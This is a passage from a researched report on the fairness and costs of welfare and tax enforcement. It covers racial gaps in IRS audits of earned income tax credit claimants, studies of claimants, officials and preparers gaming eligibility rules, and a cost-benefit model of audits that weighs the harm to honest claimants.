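
### Later evidence and other ethnic groups

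The main results are for tax year 2014, but Elzayn and colleagues found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. Hertz and three other IRS officials later reproduced the main finding and concluded that the gap was fairly stable over time. In May 2023, the head of the IRS acknowledged that the agency might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates. Since 2018, the number of audits has fallen and the IRS has replaced the Dependent Database's scoring model, so the 2014 rates shouldn't be read as current.

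Hertz's group also suggested that dishonest tax preparers may account for part of the gap, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research finds algorithms unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias*. The original study could not test this well. Elzayn and colleagues found that the gap stayed the same after they adjusted for whether a taxpayer used a preparer, but that adjustment treats all preparers alike. If dishonest preparers find more of their clients in Black neighborhoods, the gap could partly reflect errors that the clients didn't make.

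The race estimates have held up reasonably well. Elzayn and colleagues tried four other ways of calculating the probabilities, including one that used neighborhood alone, and repeated the analysis using only returns with complete information. The lower bound for the gap among EITC claimants never fell below 1.6 points. In six more states whose voter records include race, the two covariances followed much the same pattern as in North Carolina.

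In *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025) tested the name-and-address method on tax records linked to recorded race and ethnicity. They found that it overstates the probability that non-White people are White and understates racial differences in the EITC. Their result concerns the credit itself, so it doesn't provide a correction for audit rates, but it makes it less likely that the method alone produced the audit gap. Elzayn and colleagues also cite a 2024 working paper in which the same three economists confirmed the gap among residents of certain tax-subsidized apartments across the country.

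Researchers know much less about other ethnic groups. Elzayn and colleagues grouped White, Hispanic and Asian taxpayers, along with people who reported more than one race, as "non-Black". If the IRS audits Hispanic claimants more often than White ones, this grouping hides that disparity, and the gap between Black and White claimants is wider than the published figures. A change of target that helps Black claimants, because fewer of them hide large business incomes, could also raise the audit rate of another group with more self-employed people.

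## Field evidence that claimants and intermediaries game the rules

Audits rarely show whether a wrong claim was deliberate, so economists measure gaming by looking for patterns that honest mistakes wouldn't produce, such as a cluster of claims just on the favorable side of an eligibility threshold, or a change in what people report soon after they learn a rule.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began giving poor families a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on about two dozen questions about housing, utilities, schooling and household makeup. Municipal officials sent interviewers door to door and processed the answers locally. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million urban residents interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

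Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Surveys of similar households in 1997 and 2003, in which nobody's benefits were at stake, showed no such jump at 47. Camacho and Conover also ruled out a quirk in the formula as the cause and found no sign that interviewers had moved to poorer neighborhoods.

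The researchers recalculated each score from the recorded answers to find out how the scores had changed. Most matched, so officials had rarely just typed in a lower score, and someone had changed the answers instead. The researchers then looked for municipalities and months in which unusually many families had the same results on all four parts of the questionnaire. They found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar records. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people in a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. These people lived in different neighborhoods but had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk, which suggests that the matching answers came from officials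 rather than from neighbors copying each other.

Local politicians had a motive, because people who gained health insurance might vote for the mayor's party. In the six months before a mayoral election, the break at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been close. A one standard deviation increase in the closeness of the election was associated with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in the break. The researchers found no such relationship in interviews from other months. This correlation is modest, but its timing is hard to explain without politics.

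Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, which cost about 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. Some of this money went to people who were not well off. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of exactly 47 lived on about $49 a month each, adjusted for local prices. An official who lowered a family's score from 49 to 46 broke the rules, but may have insured people almost as poor as their eligible neighbors.

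Families could game the score too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions and borrowing or lending children before an interview. Their method would mostly miss this, because a family that hides a television leaves a record that looks like any other. Evidence from other countries suggests that households do respond. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found sizable bunching at a benefit threshold in the country of Georgia and attribute it to households themselves. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite an experiment in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport ownership by 16 percent in a later survey.

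Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, so officials no longer had a pamphlet explaining it. But Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the second version too.

### Paying people to game a model in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested how well ordinary people could game a formula they knew, and how much an agency could limit the damage by planning for gaming. The Colombian records can't show either. The 1,557 participants, all smartphone owners in Nairobi, installed an app that recorded how they used their phones but not what they said or wrote. The researchers modeled the app on lending apps, which use such data to decide who gets a loan.

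The experiment had three parts. In some weeks participants got a flat payment, so the team could observe their normal behavior. In others the app paid them to change one behavior, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last part it offered up to 1,000 shillings if a model classified them as having a high income or some other characteristic. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different amounts of phone use. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls made (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix).

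The team used the single-behavior weeks to estimate how hard each behavior was to change. They assumed that changing a behavior by n units a week costs a person ½cn² cents, where c is larger for behaviors that are harder to change. If a formula pays β cents per unit, the most profitable change is β/c units a week. The value of c was about 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. Under the standard model of income, people earned 0.625 cents for each call made and lost 0.395 cents for each text sent. A typical person should therefore make about one extra call a week (0.625/0.48) and send about eleven fewer texts (0.395/0.035).

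Some people find it easier than others to cut the number of texts they send, so a low count becomes partly a sign of skill at gaming. If everyone sent eleven fewer texts, adding a constant to the model would correct for it. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behavior twice as easily as someone at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology found it only 9 percent easier than others, so most of the variation came from things the researchers couldn't observe.

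They then built a gaming-resistant model, with weights set to predict well after people have responded to the model. For income, this cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, which reduces the expected change from eleven texts to three. The new model also uses evening texts as an input instead of texts received, because evening texts are harder to manipulate.

The team measured each model's error by comparing what the app paid people with what it would have paid if it had known the truth about them:

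| Model | Typical error, formula hidden | Typical error, formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Gaming-resistant | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the formula therefore increased the standard model's error by 23 percent. If an institution switched to the gaming-resistant model when it published its formula, its error would rise by only 9 percent. These figures combine several characteristics. For income alone, the difference between the two models once people saw the formula was too small to distinguish from chance. Both models were also poor predictors to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment.

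Participants who saw only the offer mostly guessed wrong about what the model rewarded. Of the estimated changes in their behavior, 38.5 percent were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when participants saw the formula. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites these noisy responses as evidence against theories that assume everyone responds perfectly, and notes that some of those theories' stable solutions exist only if everyone does. The Kenyan team's model also overestimated people's gaming. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard model when participants saw its formula, but the actual error was $4.64.

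Secrecy worked against most participants, but they had only a week and could gain only a few dollars. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 news story about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for months. He worked out its rules, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

Retraining a standard model was an unreliable alternative to using the gaming-resistant one. In simulations based on the experiment, the repeatedly retrained model caught up after about four rounds and then got worse. The model that predicted intelligence ended up less accurate than it would have been without retraining.

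The experiment measured people's ability to game a model, not their willingness to. The researchers invited participants to do it, explained how, and imposed no penalty, whereas a benefit claimant who games the rules risks a fine and may feel guilty. An agency would also struggle to copy the method, because it can't randomly vary what the law pays people for each answer. The researchers tried a cheaper approach, asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to different rewards, but the costs of gaming implied by these guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured ones.

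### The income that yields the largest credit

US tax returns provide evidence of gaming by people who were neither officials nor paid participants. The EITC stops rising with earnings at a point called the first kink, which was $17,880 for a single parent of two in tax year 2025. Below that point, each extra dollar of self-employment income added 40 cents to the credit and cost about 14 cents in self-employment tax. Above it, the credit stayed the same while the tax kept rising.

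Suppose a house cleaner with two children earned $8,000 in cash. If she reports $17,880, her credit rises by $3,952 and her tax by about $1,400, so she gains roughly $2,550 by inventing income. This ignores other credits and some smaller adjustments. Another cleaner who earned $22,000 would gain most by hiding $4,120 of it. An agency that looks only for hidden income would miss the first cleaner, who gained far more than the second.

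In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) found that reported incomes piled up at the first kink in the credit schedule, but only among the self-employed. Employees face the same schedule, but their employers report their wages. Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could explain the pattern. The self-employed can also choose their hours more freely, so some might have stopped working once they reached the kink, but few people could control a year's earnings that precisely.

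Taxpayers have to know where the kink is to aim for it. Surveys have found that most eligible families know the credit exists, but far fewer understand how it changes with income. In *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts*, Chetty, Friedman and Saez used tax records for everyone eligible for the credit from 1996 to 2009 and found that bunching among the self-employed varied widely by area. People who moved to an area with more bunching began to report incomes closer to the kink, but those who moved to an area with less bunching did not shift away from it. This suggests that people learn to aim for the kink from neighbors or local preparers and remember how after they move.

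Chetty and colleagues also found that wages in high-bunching areas were more concentrated around the incomes that bring the largest credit. Since employers report wages, these workers had probably changed how much they worked. They were responding to the credit but not gaming it, because their returns were accurate.

### Danish audits and warning letters

Bunching reveals only the gaming near a kink. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured evasion more directly, through an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both groups. It told some that an audit was certain and others that the chance was one half.

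The audits found almost no evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Since third parties report most Danish income, overall evasion was modest. Past audits and warning letters both increased self-reported income the following year, but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

This supports one of Sandmo's explanations for why people evade less than the standard theory predicts. It also suggests that benefit systems are most open to gaming where they rely on claimants' word about where a child sleeps or whether a couple lives together. But a warning letter can make an honest person check her receipts more carefully, so the increase in reported income after a letter doesn't measure deliberate evasion alone.

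### Preparers and insurers

For *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), GAO investigators posed as taxpayers at 19 preparers' offices to see what preparers do with the facts their clients give them. Only two preparers calculated the correct refund. In 12 of the 19 visits, the preparer left out income that no employer had reported, such as cash tips. In 3 of the 10 visits where the question arose, the preparer claimed the EITC for a child who didn't qualify.

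The errors ranged from a refund $52 too small to one $3,718 too large. Honest mistakes should be large in both directions, so the skew toward larger refunds suggests that at least some preparers were trying to increase them. Nineteen visits are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show how a client who answers truthfully can still end up with a false return.

US health insurance offers better data on intermediaries. Private insurers cover many people under Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled Americans, and the government pays these insurers more for patients with more serious diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that the same patient's diagnoses make them look 6 to 16 percent more expensive to treat in a private plan than in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors. The difference comes from how doctors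 and insurers record the patient's health.

An agency with limited staff needs to know which insurers game the rules most. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) proposes ranking them by treating each insurer as if it were a treatment in a medical trial. Suppose insurer A records diabetes with complications in 30 percent of its patients and insurer B in 20 percent. Some of that gap may exist because A's patients are older and sicker. The method uses patients' other characteristics to estimate how often B would have recorded the diagnosis in patients like A's. If the estimate is 22 percent, A records the diagnosis 8 percentage points more often than B would, so A ranks above B.

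The method ranks insurers but can't measure the amount of fraud, because insurer B may also exaggerate and nobody knows how often an honest insurer would record the diagnosis. It also depends on the data capturing every important difference between the two sets of patients. An insurer that sends nurses to people's homes and finds real, untreated diabetes would rank high even though its diagnoses are correct.

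Such a method is hard to test because real records rarely show who is gaming. The researchers evaluated rankings with a score that gives the most credit for placing the worst offenders near the top, which suits an agency that can investigate only a few. Data from private insurers aren't widely available, so the case study looked at health care providers in traditional Medicare, using data on 37,893 people who had a claim in 2018. The case study therefore demonstrates the method but doesn't identify which insurers game most. A tax agency could rank preparers the same way, by comparing how often they claim a child or report an income at the kink for similar clients.

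### Organized fraud and false claims written with AI

Preparers and insurers usually start with real clients, but organized groups can invent claimants or steal their identities. The unemployment programs of the COVID-19 pandemic gave these groups an opportunity to do so. In 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others who didn't qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance. At first, applicants could certify their own eligibility without proof that they had worked. In *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Weidinger (2026) cites the Labor Department's estimate that 36 percent of the program's payments were improper and argues that this understates the losses.

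GAO estimated in 2023 that all unemployment programs together lost $100 billion to $135 billion to fraud alone during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of what they paid out. In 2021, the head of ID.me, a company that sold identity checks to state unemployment offices, had told the news site Axios that fraud had taken more than $400 billion, about three times GAO's highest figure. Both figures are estimates, but GAO published its method and was not selling identity checks.

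Court cases give smaller and firmer numbers. In 2024 a London court sentenced five people for stealing more than £50 million in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Prosecutors said the group submitted thousands of false claims between 2016 and 2021, using forged tenancy agreements, payslips and letters from landlords, employers and doctors. When officials rejected a claim, the group tried again with new documents. The group did this before chatbots that write fluent text were widely available.

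AI makes such work cheaper, as documented in US student aid. *How scammers are using AI to steal college financial aid* (Associated Press, 2025) describes fraudsters who enrolled in online courses under stolen identities and used chatbots to do the coursework until the aid arrived. California's community colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrollments and at least $11.1 million in unrecoverable aid. That is about $50 per suspected enrollment, so most attempts must have earned little or nothing, and the fraud can be profitable only if each attempt costs almost nothing.

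Neither the California figures nor official improper payment rates show how many applications or claims involved AI. Companies that sell fraud detection software publish figures on forged documents and faked faces, but these usually count what their own software flagged. These counts may include false alarms, and the companies' customers may face more fraud than other organizations do. Flags could also rise because the software became more sensitive.

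Cheap AI-generated text would weaken some of the evidence that exposed earlier fraud. Colombian officials revealed their fraud by entering the same answers thousands of times, and a language model could have varied every record. It could not have hidden the cluster of scores below the cutoff of 47, because the purpose of the fraud was to get people under it. Groups that steal from benefit programs must collect the money somewhere, so shared bank accounts can still connect claims that look unrelated.

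Forged documents may affect honest claimants mostly through how agencies react to them. For example, a school letter is among the best evidence an aunt has that her nephew lived with her. If anyone can forge a convincing letter in seconds, examiners may stop trusting letters and ask for proof that is harder to get, and fraudsters with good software could adapt to the change more easily than the aunt could.

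### Individuals, organized groups and honest mistakes

Nobody has measured how much gaming comes from individuals and how much from organized groups. Even in Colombia, the 415,000 people with suspicious records are only about one in seven of the three million whose scores Camacho and Conover think changed. Officials may have altered the rest in smaller batches, or interviewers and families may have altered them one at a time. The clearest cases of individual gaming, at the EITC kink and in the Danish audits, involve income that only the taxpayer reports. They don't show how often people lie about children, because a child either qualifies or doesn't, so false claims don't make returns cluster at any particular number.

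The largest documented schemes involved people who handled many claims and could learn from each one. A group that files 1,000 false claims can do as much damage as 1,000 people who each file one, and it can use what it learns about the rules in every claim. An agency that counts wrong claims without linking them may therefore mistake one organized fraud for widespread cheating by the poor. The penalties it then adopts would fall on claimants, while the organizers could switch to new identities.

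Honest mistakes should look different from gaming when there are enough claims to compare. Honest mistakes sometimes cost the claimant money, and they don't cluster on one side of an eligibility line or suddenly increase when officials receive a pamphlet. But none of these signs can prove that a particular claimant is gaming the rules. A cleaner who reports exactly $17,880 may have earned exactly that. If the IRS gave her a higher risk score for being at the kink, it would be using good evidence about self-employed people as a group to select someone whose return might be correct.

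## Studies of what checks cost the people checked

Whether the IRS should audit the cleaner who reports exactly $17,880 depends on both how likely her return is to be wrong and how much an audit would burden her if it is right. Researchers know far more about how much money audits bring in than about how much they burden honest people. Even a modest burden changes which claims are worth checking.

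### A threshold for checking a claim

Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong, G the gain from catching a wrong claim, H the harm a check does to an honest claimant, and k the agency's cost per check. A check brings G with probability p, does harm H with probability 1 − p, and always costs k. It is worth making if pG − (1 − p)H − k is positive, which means

p > (H + k) / (G + H).

Suppose G is $3,000, a little below the average credit on returns the IRS audits by mail, and k is $23, the cost of examiners' time that Elzayn and colleagues reported for most EITC audits. An agency that ignores the cost to honest claimants (H = 0) should check any claim with more than a 0.8 percent chance of being wrong (23/3,000), and nearly every claim it receives exceeds that threshold. If a check costs an honest claimant $1,000, the threshold rises to about 26 percent (1,023/4,000).

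The agency's own cost matters much less once H is included. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* puts an average EITC audit at five hours, which would cost $250 at $50 an hour. That cost raises the threshold from 0.8 to 8 percent if H is zero, but only from 26 to 31 percent if H is $1,000.

H also differs between claimants. A man who has savings and his documents at hand might lose $200, while a woman who falls behind on her rent might lose $3,000. The threshold for a check is a 7 percent chance of error for him and 50 percent for her, but a risk score estimates only p, so an agency that ranks claims by score treats them alike. An agency can also reduce H. If asking for one document without freezing the money cut H from $1,000 to $200, the agency could justify checking claims with a 7 percent chance of error.

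Much of G is a transfer. When the IRS withholds $3,000 from someone who wasn't entitled to it, the Treasury gains $3,000 and the claimant loses the same amount, but the agency's accounts record only the Treasury's gain. An economist might give the claimant's loss half weight, because he had no right to the money but may well be poor. G then falls to $1,500 and the threshold rises to about 41 percent. If the loss gets full weight, G is zero, and checking can be justified only by deterrence, fairness to people who follow the rules, or the cost of raising the same money through other taxes.

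An honest claimant who can't prove her claim also loses her credit, and the Treasury keeps the money. Congress meant her to have the credit, so few people would dismiss her loss as a transfer, and it belongs in H. If the agency books the money as recovered, it counts her loss in G instead, and its mistakes lower the threshold when they should raise it.

### Half a million audits by mail

*The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) followed about 510,000 people whom the IRS audited by mail and 981,000 whom it flagged but didn't audit. Most of the researchers worked at the IRS or the Treasury and could see the secret variables the IRS uses to choose whom to audit.

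The IRS may audit one return and pass over another with a similar score, partly because the number of returns coming in varies during the filing season. The team used this variation to compare similar returns, because the IRS picks returns that look wrong and comparing audited people with everyone else would be misleading. They grouped returns from 2008 to 2015 by score and by the rules they had triggered, and dropped any group in which the IRS had audited everyone or no one. They weighted the remaining returns so that the audited and unaudited sides matched, then measured how much the gap between them had changed from its average over the four years before selection.

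The sample leaves out married couples filing jointly and claimants with the very highest risk scores, whom the IRS nearly always audits. It is still drawn from the top 6 percent of EITC claimants by risk. The people in it are also poor, with average reported income of about $14,000 for those with self-employment income and $17,000 for the rest, whom the researchers call wage earners. The credit in dispute averaged $4,200 for the first group and $3,500 for wage earners, or about 30 and 20 percent of a year's income.

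| How the audit ended | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Letter undeliverable | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| No reply | 43.2% | 41.7% |
| Credit refused, claimant signed to agree | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Credit refused after some reply, no signed agreement | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| Credit partly allowed | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Credit allowed in full | 7.5% | 8.9% |

More than half of these people never replied, and the IRS refused the whole credit in over 90 percent of cases. The claimant agreed that the claim was wrong in only about 15 percent of audits, and the IRS agreed that it was right in 8 or 9 percent, so the true share of wrong claims could be anywhere from about 15 to 92 percent. Guyton and colleagues presume that some who dropped out were eligible, but say the number is unknown.

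Research audits narrow the range, because examiners usually deal with the taxpayer in person or by phone. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, about 86 percent of the returns ranked highest by a model designed to find overclaimed credits had overclaimed one. If that figure applies to mail audits, most people who ignored the letter had claimed too much, but about one in seven of all the people audited had not.

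Within the sample, the variables that drove selection were poor predictors of how an audit would end. Women were slightly more likely than men to have their claims upheld, as were self-employed people who also had a wage statement from an employer. Either better paperwork or more valid claims could explain these differences.

### Claims, filing and work after an audit

A year after selection, about 65 percent of the unaudited group still claimed the credit. The audited group had fallen far behind.

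| Effect one year after the audit | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed the EITC | −30.5 points | −29.3 points |
| Filed a tax return | −22.2 points | −14.7 points |
| Someone else claimed the child | +8.1 points | +7.2 points |
| Nobody claimed the child | +13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Reported wages on a return | −7.6 points | −14.3 points |
| Had a wage statement from an employer | −1.0 point | −2.1 points |
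| Average refund | −$1,682 | −$1,829 |

Audits reduced refunds over seven years by a total of about $5,200 per self-employed person and $7,000 per wage earner. The yearly effect shrinks over time, mainly because unaudited people also stop claiming, probably as their children grow up. It lasts longer among parents of young children.

The evidence that audits stop people working is weak. The drops of 1.0 and 2.1 points in employers' wage statements have standard errors of 0.8 and 1.2 points, so they could be due to chance. The larger drop in wages reported on returns comes partly from people who no longer filed. All the wage earners had reported wages on the return the IRS flagged, but employers had sent the IRS a statement for only 45 percent of them. Reported wages also fell most between $10,000 and $20,000, roughly where the credit is largest. This pattern would be expected if audits stop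 some people from inventing wages, but cash workers who stop filing could also produce a similar one.

The fall in claims is ambiguous in the same way. The audits may have stopped ineligible people from claiming, or they may have led eligible people to give up money Congress meant for them. An increase in children whom nobody claims is consistent with either. People whose letters came back undelivered cut their claims almost as much as people who simply didn't reply, even though they knew only that their refund hadn't come and can't have learned the rules from the letter.

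It is far from certain that audits discourage later claims by people whose proof the IRS accepted. In the main sample, the share of these people who claimed the following year fell by 9 percentage points among the self-employed and 7 among wage earners, compared with unaudited people. In the full set of mail audits, however, it fell by only 2 points among the self-employed and rose by 5 among wage earners. People who fail to prove their claims face an extra obstacle, because they must attach a special form the next time they claim, and some tax software can't send that form electronically.

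By contrast, claimants with a higher estimated chance of audit were more likely than others to keep filing and claiming afterwards. If those estimates track the real risk of noncompliance, mail audits have the weakest deterrent effect on the people the IRS has most reason to suspect.

### Frozen refunds and misread letters

The IRS usually sends the audit letter four to eight weeks after a claimant files. She has 30 days to reply, and her refund is on hold. If she never answers, the audit lasts about six months. An eligible claimant who borrowed $3,500 at 25 percent a year to cover those six months would pay about $440 in interest, even if the IRS eventually released her refund. Guyton and colleagues had tax records but no bank or rent records, so they couldn't see whether people borrowed, fell behind or went without.

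Fraud filters also freeze refunds, but they are separate from EITC audits and cover taxpayers at all incomes. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026), filters for identity theft stopped about 2.6 million returns from January 1 to April 18, 2026. In that time, the IRS released roughly 1.2 million of those refunds, most after taxpayers verified their identity, and confirmed identity theft in 59,000 cases. It hadn't resolved the rest, so the final share of false positives could be well above the 44 percent it had already released.

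Taxpayers made 2.4 million calls to the phone line for people in this position, and 19 percent reached a person. A different set of filters, for suspicious income or withholding, stopped 218,000 returns, and the IRS had cleared 62,000 of them by mid-April. Counting every cause of delay, about 1.1 million people got their refunds later than normal, and they waited about five and a half weeks on average. The Taxpayer Advocate Service describes people who needed the money for rent, food and medical bills but doesn't estimate what the delays cost them.

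IRS delays can harm even claimants who reply on time. In April 2026, the IRS's main correspondence unit had about 2.9 million items waiting, 63 percent of them overdue. The Taxpayer Advocate Service warns that automated systems can hold a refund or start collecting a debt before anyone reads the taxpayer's reply.

Other people misunderstand what they receive. Guyton and colleagues cite earlier work by the National Taxpayer Advocate indicating that large shares of people under mail audit may not know it or may not understand which documents to send. In a 2016 experiment, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which the Advocate heads, wrote to taxpayers whose returns seemed to contain EITC errors. Among people whose apparent error was a duplicate claim, those who got the letter were less likely to claim the credit than a control group. The service suspected that some had thought the letter ruled them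 out of the EITC entirely, when they might still have qualified for the small credit for workers without children. The following year it added a reminder about that credit. People also have good reason to distrust official mail. During the 2026 filing season, scammers sent copies of a genuine IRS notice with a QR code that collected the victim's financial details.

Some eligible people lose at audit but win later. MacNabb (2012), in *Study of Tax Court Cases in Which the IRS Conceded*, examined cases where the IRS conceded that the taxpayer was entitled to the EITC. The risks of going to trial were rarely the reason, which suggests that most of these claimants had been right. Almost a fifth of the cases involved duplicate claims for a child, and MacNabb thought such taxpayers might need more time to gather documents. The study covers only people who went to court, so it shows that the problem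 exists but not how common it is.

Procedurally Taxing's *How Did We Get Here* reports that 28,000 EITC audits for tax year 2018, or 12 percent of those closed, ended with no change. If each audit cost an honest person $1,000, the total was $28 million. That total excludes people who lost at first but won on appeal, and eligible people who never replied.

Bans on future claims are rare, but people under two-year bans lost an average of about $4,100 a year, according to the NTA Blog's *Taxpayers Can Lose Thousands When the IRS Doesn't Follow Its Own Procedures*. The post also reports that the IRS often failed to follow its own rules when it imposed these bans. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) recommends that Congress require a manager's written approval for every ban and confirm that the Tax Court can review them.

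### What audits return, by income

Boning and colleagues studied the revenue that audits bring in. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025), two members of that team, report that audits of tax returns from 2010 to 2014 initially brought in an average of $2.17 for every dollar spent. For taxpayers between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, the figure was $3.20. High-income audits cost more, but the extra tax they brought in more than made up for it.

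The larger figures, more than $12 in the top tenth and $5 in the bottom half, come from two further steps. Boning and colleagues first used a 40 percent cut in IRS audits over those years to estimate the cost and revenue of one more audit. Revenue per audit stayed about the same, but an extra audit cost less than the average one because of economies of scale. They then followed people the IRS had audited at random and found that the extra tax they paid in later years was at least three times what the first audit had raised. This effect was fairly even across incomes.

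The team measured effects on welfare using the marginal value of public funds, which for a tax or an audit is how much the people affected lose for each dollar the government gains. By this measure, audits raise money with less loss of welfare than the other policies they considered. In an earlier version, *The Heterogeneous Welfare Impacts of Tax Enforcement*, Stuart, Hendren and colleagues (2023) concluded that more audits of high-income people would raise revenue with less loss of welfare than either more audits of low-income people or higher tax rates on either group. The IRS should therefore spend a small budget increase on auditing high-income people. Audits in the bottom half would still be profitable for the government at a return of $5, so the result isn't by itself a reason to abandon them.

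The $5 figure may not apply to EITC audits done by mail. *Costs and benefits of tax audits* (Trostle, 2023) describes the audits in the study as in-person. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out that most research on later compliance uses random, face-to-face audits, and that few studies have examined the deterrent effect of mail audits. Taxpayers may learn the rules from meeting an examiner, but they won't learn them from a letter they never open.

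In the study by Guyton and colleagues, refunds fell over seven years by a total of about 1.2 times the original credit for the self-employed and twice the credit for wage earners. In a rough comparison, this is less than the threefold effect from random audits, even if all of it were deterrence. Some of the fall is probably credit that eligible people gave up, and the figures don't subtract what the IRS paid to other taxpayers who then claimed the same children. Counting those taxpayers' claims removes about a third of the fall in EITC claims.

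Deterrence can move the threshold in either direction. If each wrong claim caught saves another $3,000 in later years, G doubles to $6,000, and with H at $1,000 the threshold drops from 26 to 15 percent. But if the audit also leads an honest claimant to give up $3,000 in later credits, which a revenue estimate would count as money saved too, H becomes $4,000 and the threshold rises to 40 percent.

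### What missed fraud costs

Agencies that check too little also do harm. Other taxpayers or programs have to cover the money lost to wrong claims, and identity theft victims can face long delays. The Taxpayer Advocate Service counts more than 500,000 people waiting an average of about 20 months for the IRS to resolve their cases. Typically a thief has filed first in their name or used a child's Social Security number. Stricter filters might have spared some of them the wait, while freezing more legitimate returns.

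A false claim for a child can also make it harder for the person entitled to claim that child to do so. In the Guyton sample, another taxpayer was 7 or 8 percentage points more likely to claim the child after an audit. Some of these people were probably entitled to the claim and benefited from the audit of someone else. Others may have been relatives trying the same claim under their own names.

The threshold rule also leaves out how checks affect the behavior of people who are never checked. It treats p as fixed, but if everyone knew that the IRS ignored claims with less than a 26 percent chance of error, more people would learn to make false claims that look safe, and p would rise. Occasional checks below the threshold can therefore be worthwhile, even though each one looks like a loss. None of these studies measured how many false claims the prospect of a mail audit prevents.

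Effects on public trust are even harder to value in dollars. The 1997 deal that paired EITC funding with tighter enforcement suggests that a credit with a reputation for fraud is politically vulnerable, and eligible families would lose far more from its repeal than from audits. Mass wrongful accusations also damage trust. Either effect could outweigh everything else in the calculation, but there is no credible dollar estimate for either.

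### Measured quantities and guesses

| Quantity | Measured | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| k, the agency's cost | Examiners' time | Share of overhead, calls and appeals |
| p, the chance a claim is wrong | Error rates in research audits | Error rate among people who never answer a letter |
| G, the gain | Credit withheld, later fall in refunds | Weight on the claimant's loss, deterrence of people never audited |
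| H, the harm | Length of audits, some refund delays | Debt and stress, eligible people who lose or give up the credit |

H is the weakest of the four estimates, so it is useful to calculate how large H could be before a check stopped being worthwhile. The limit is (pG − k)/(1 − p). With G at $3,000 and p at 86 percent, the limit is about $18,000, or about $9,000 if the claimant's loss is given half weight. Audits of the returns most likely to be wrong are therefore worthwhile under almost any reasonable guess about harm.

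If a claim is as likely to be right as wrong, the limit on H is only about $2,950. Suppose an honest claimant has an even chance of failing to prove a $3,500 credit, an expected loss of $1,750. Waiting adds $440 in interest, and a one-in-four chance that she skips a later claim of the same size adds $875. H is then $3,065, so the audit does slightly more harm than good. If her chance of failing to prove the claim were one in three, H would be about $2,480 and the audit would be worthwhile.

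## What outside investigators found inside benefit-fraud models

Much of what is known about IRS audits comes from researchers who worked with the agency's records. European welfare agencies have rarely given outsiders such access, so journalists and campaigners have worked out how the agencies' models operate from records requests, published code and, in one case, a city's mistake. In Rotterdam they got a trained model but not the results of investigations. In France they got the formula and some statistics about groups. In Sweden they got the results of investigations but not the model. Amsterdam gave them most of what they needed.

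What investigators can find depends on the data they can access. Suppose a model flags 20 percent of single mothers and 10 percent of other claimants. Anyone with the model, or with a list of the people it flagged, can measure that gap. But single mothers may also have more errors in their claims, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the model wrongly flags them more often. To find out, an investigator needs the results of checks, ideally including some random ones, to compare how often the model flags people in each group whose claims are correct. Even if those rates are equal, wrongly flagged people in one group can suffer more harm if they get home visits while those in the other group get letters.

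### Rotterdam: a model without results

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, it ranked them with a model that the consultancy Accenture helped build, and each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, analyzed the model and published the findings with the magazine WIRED.

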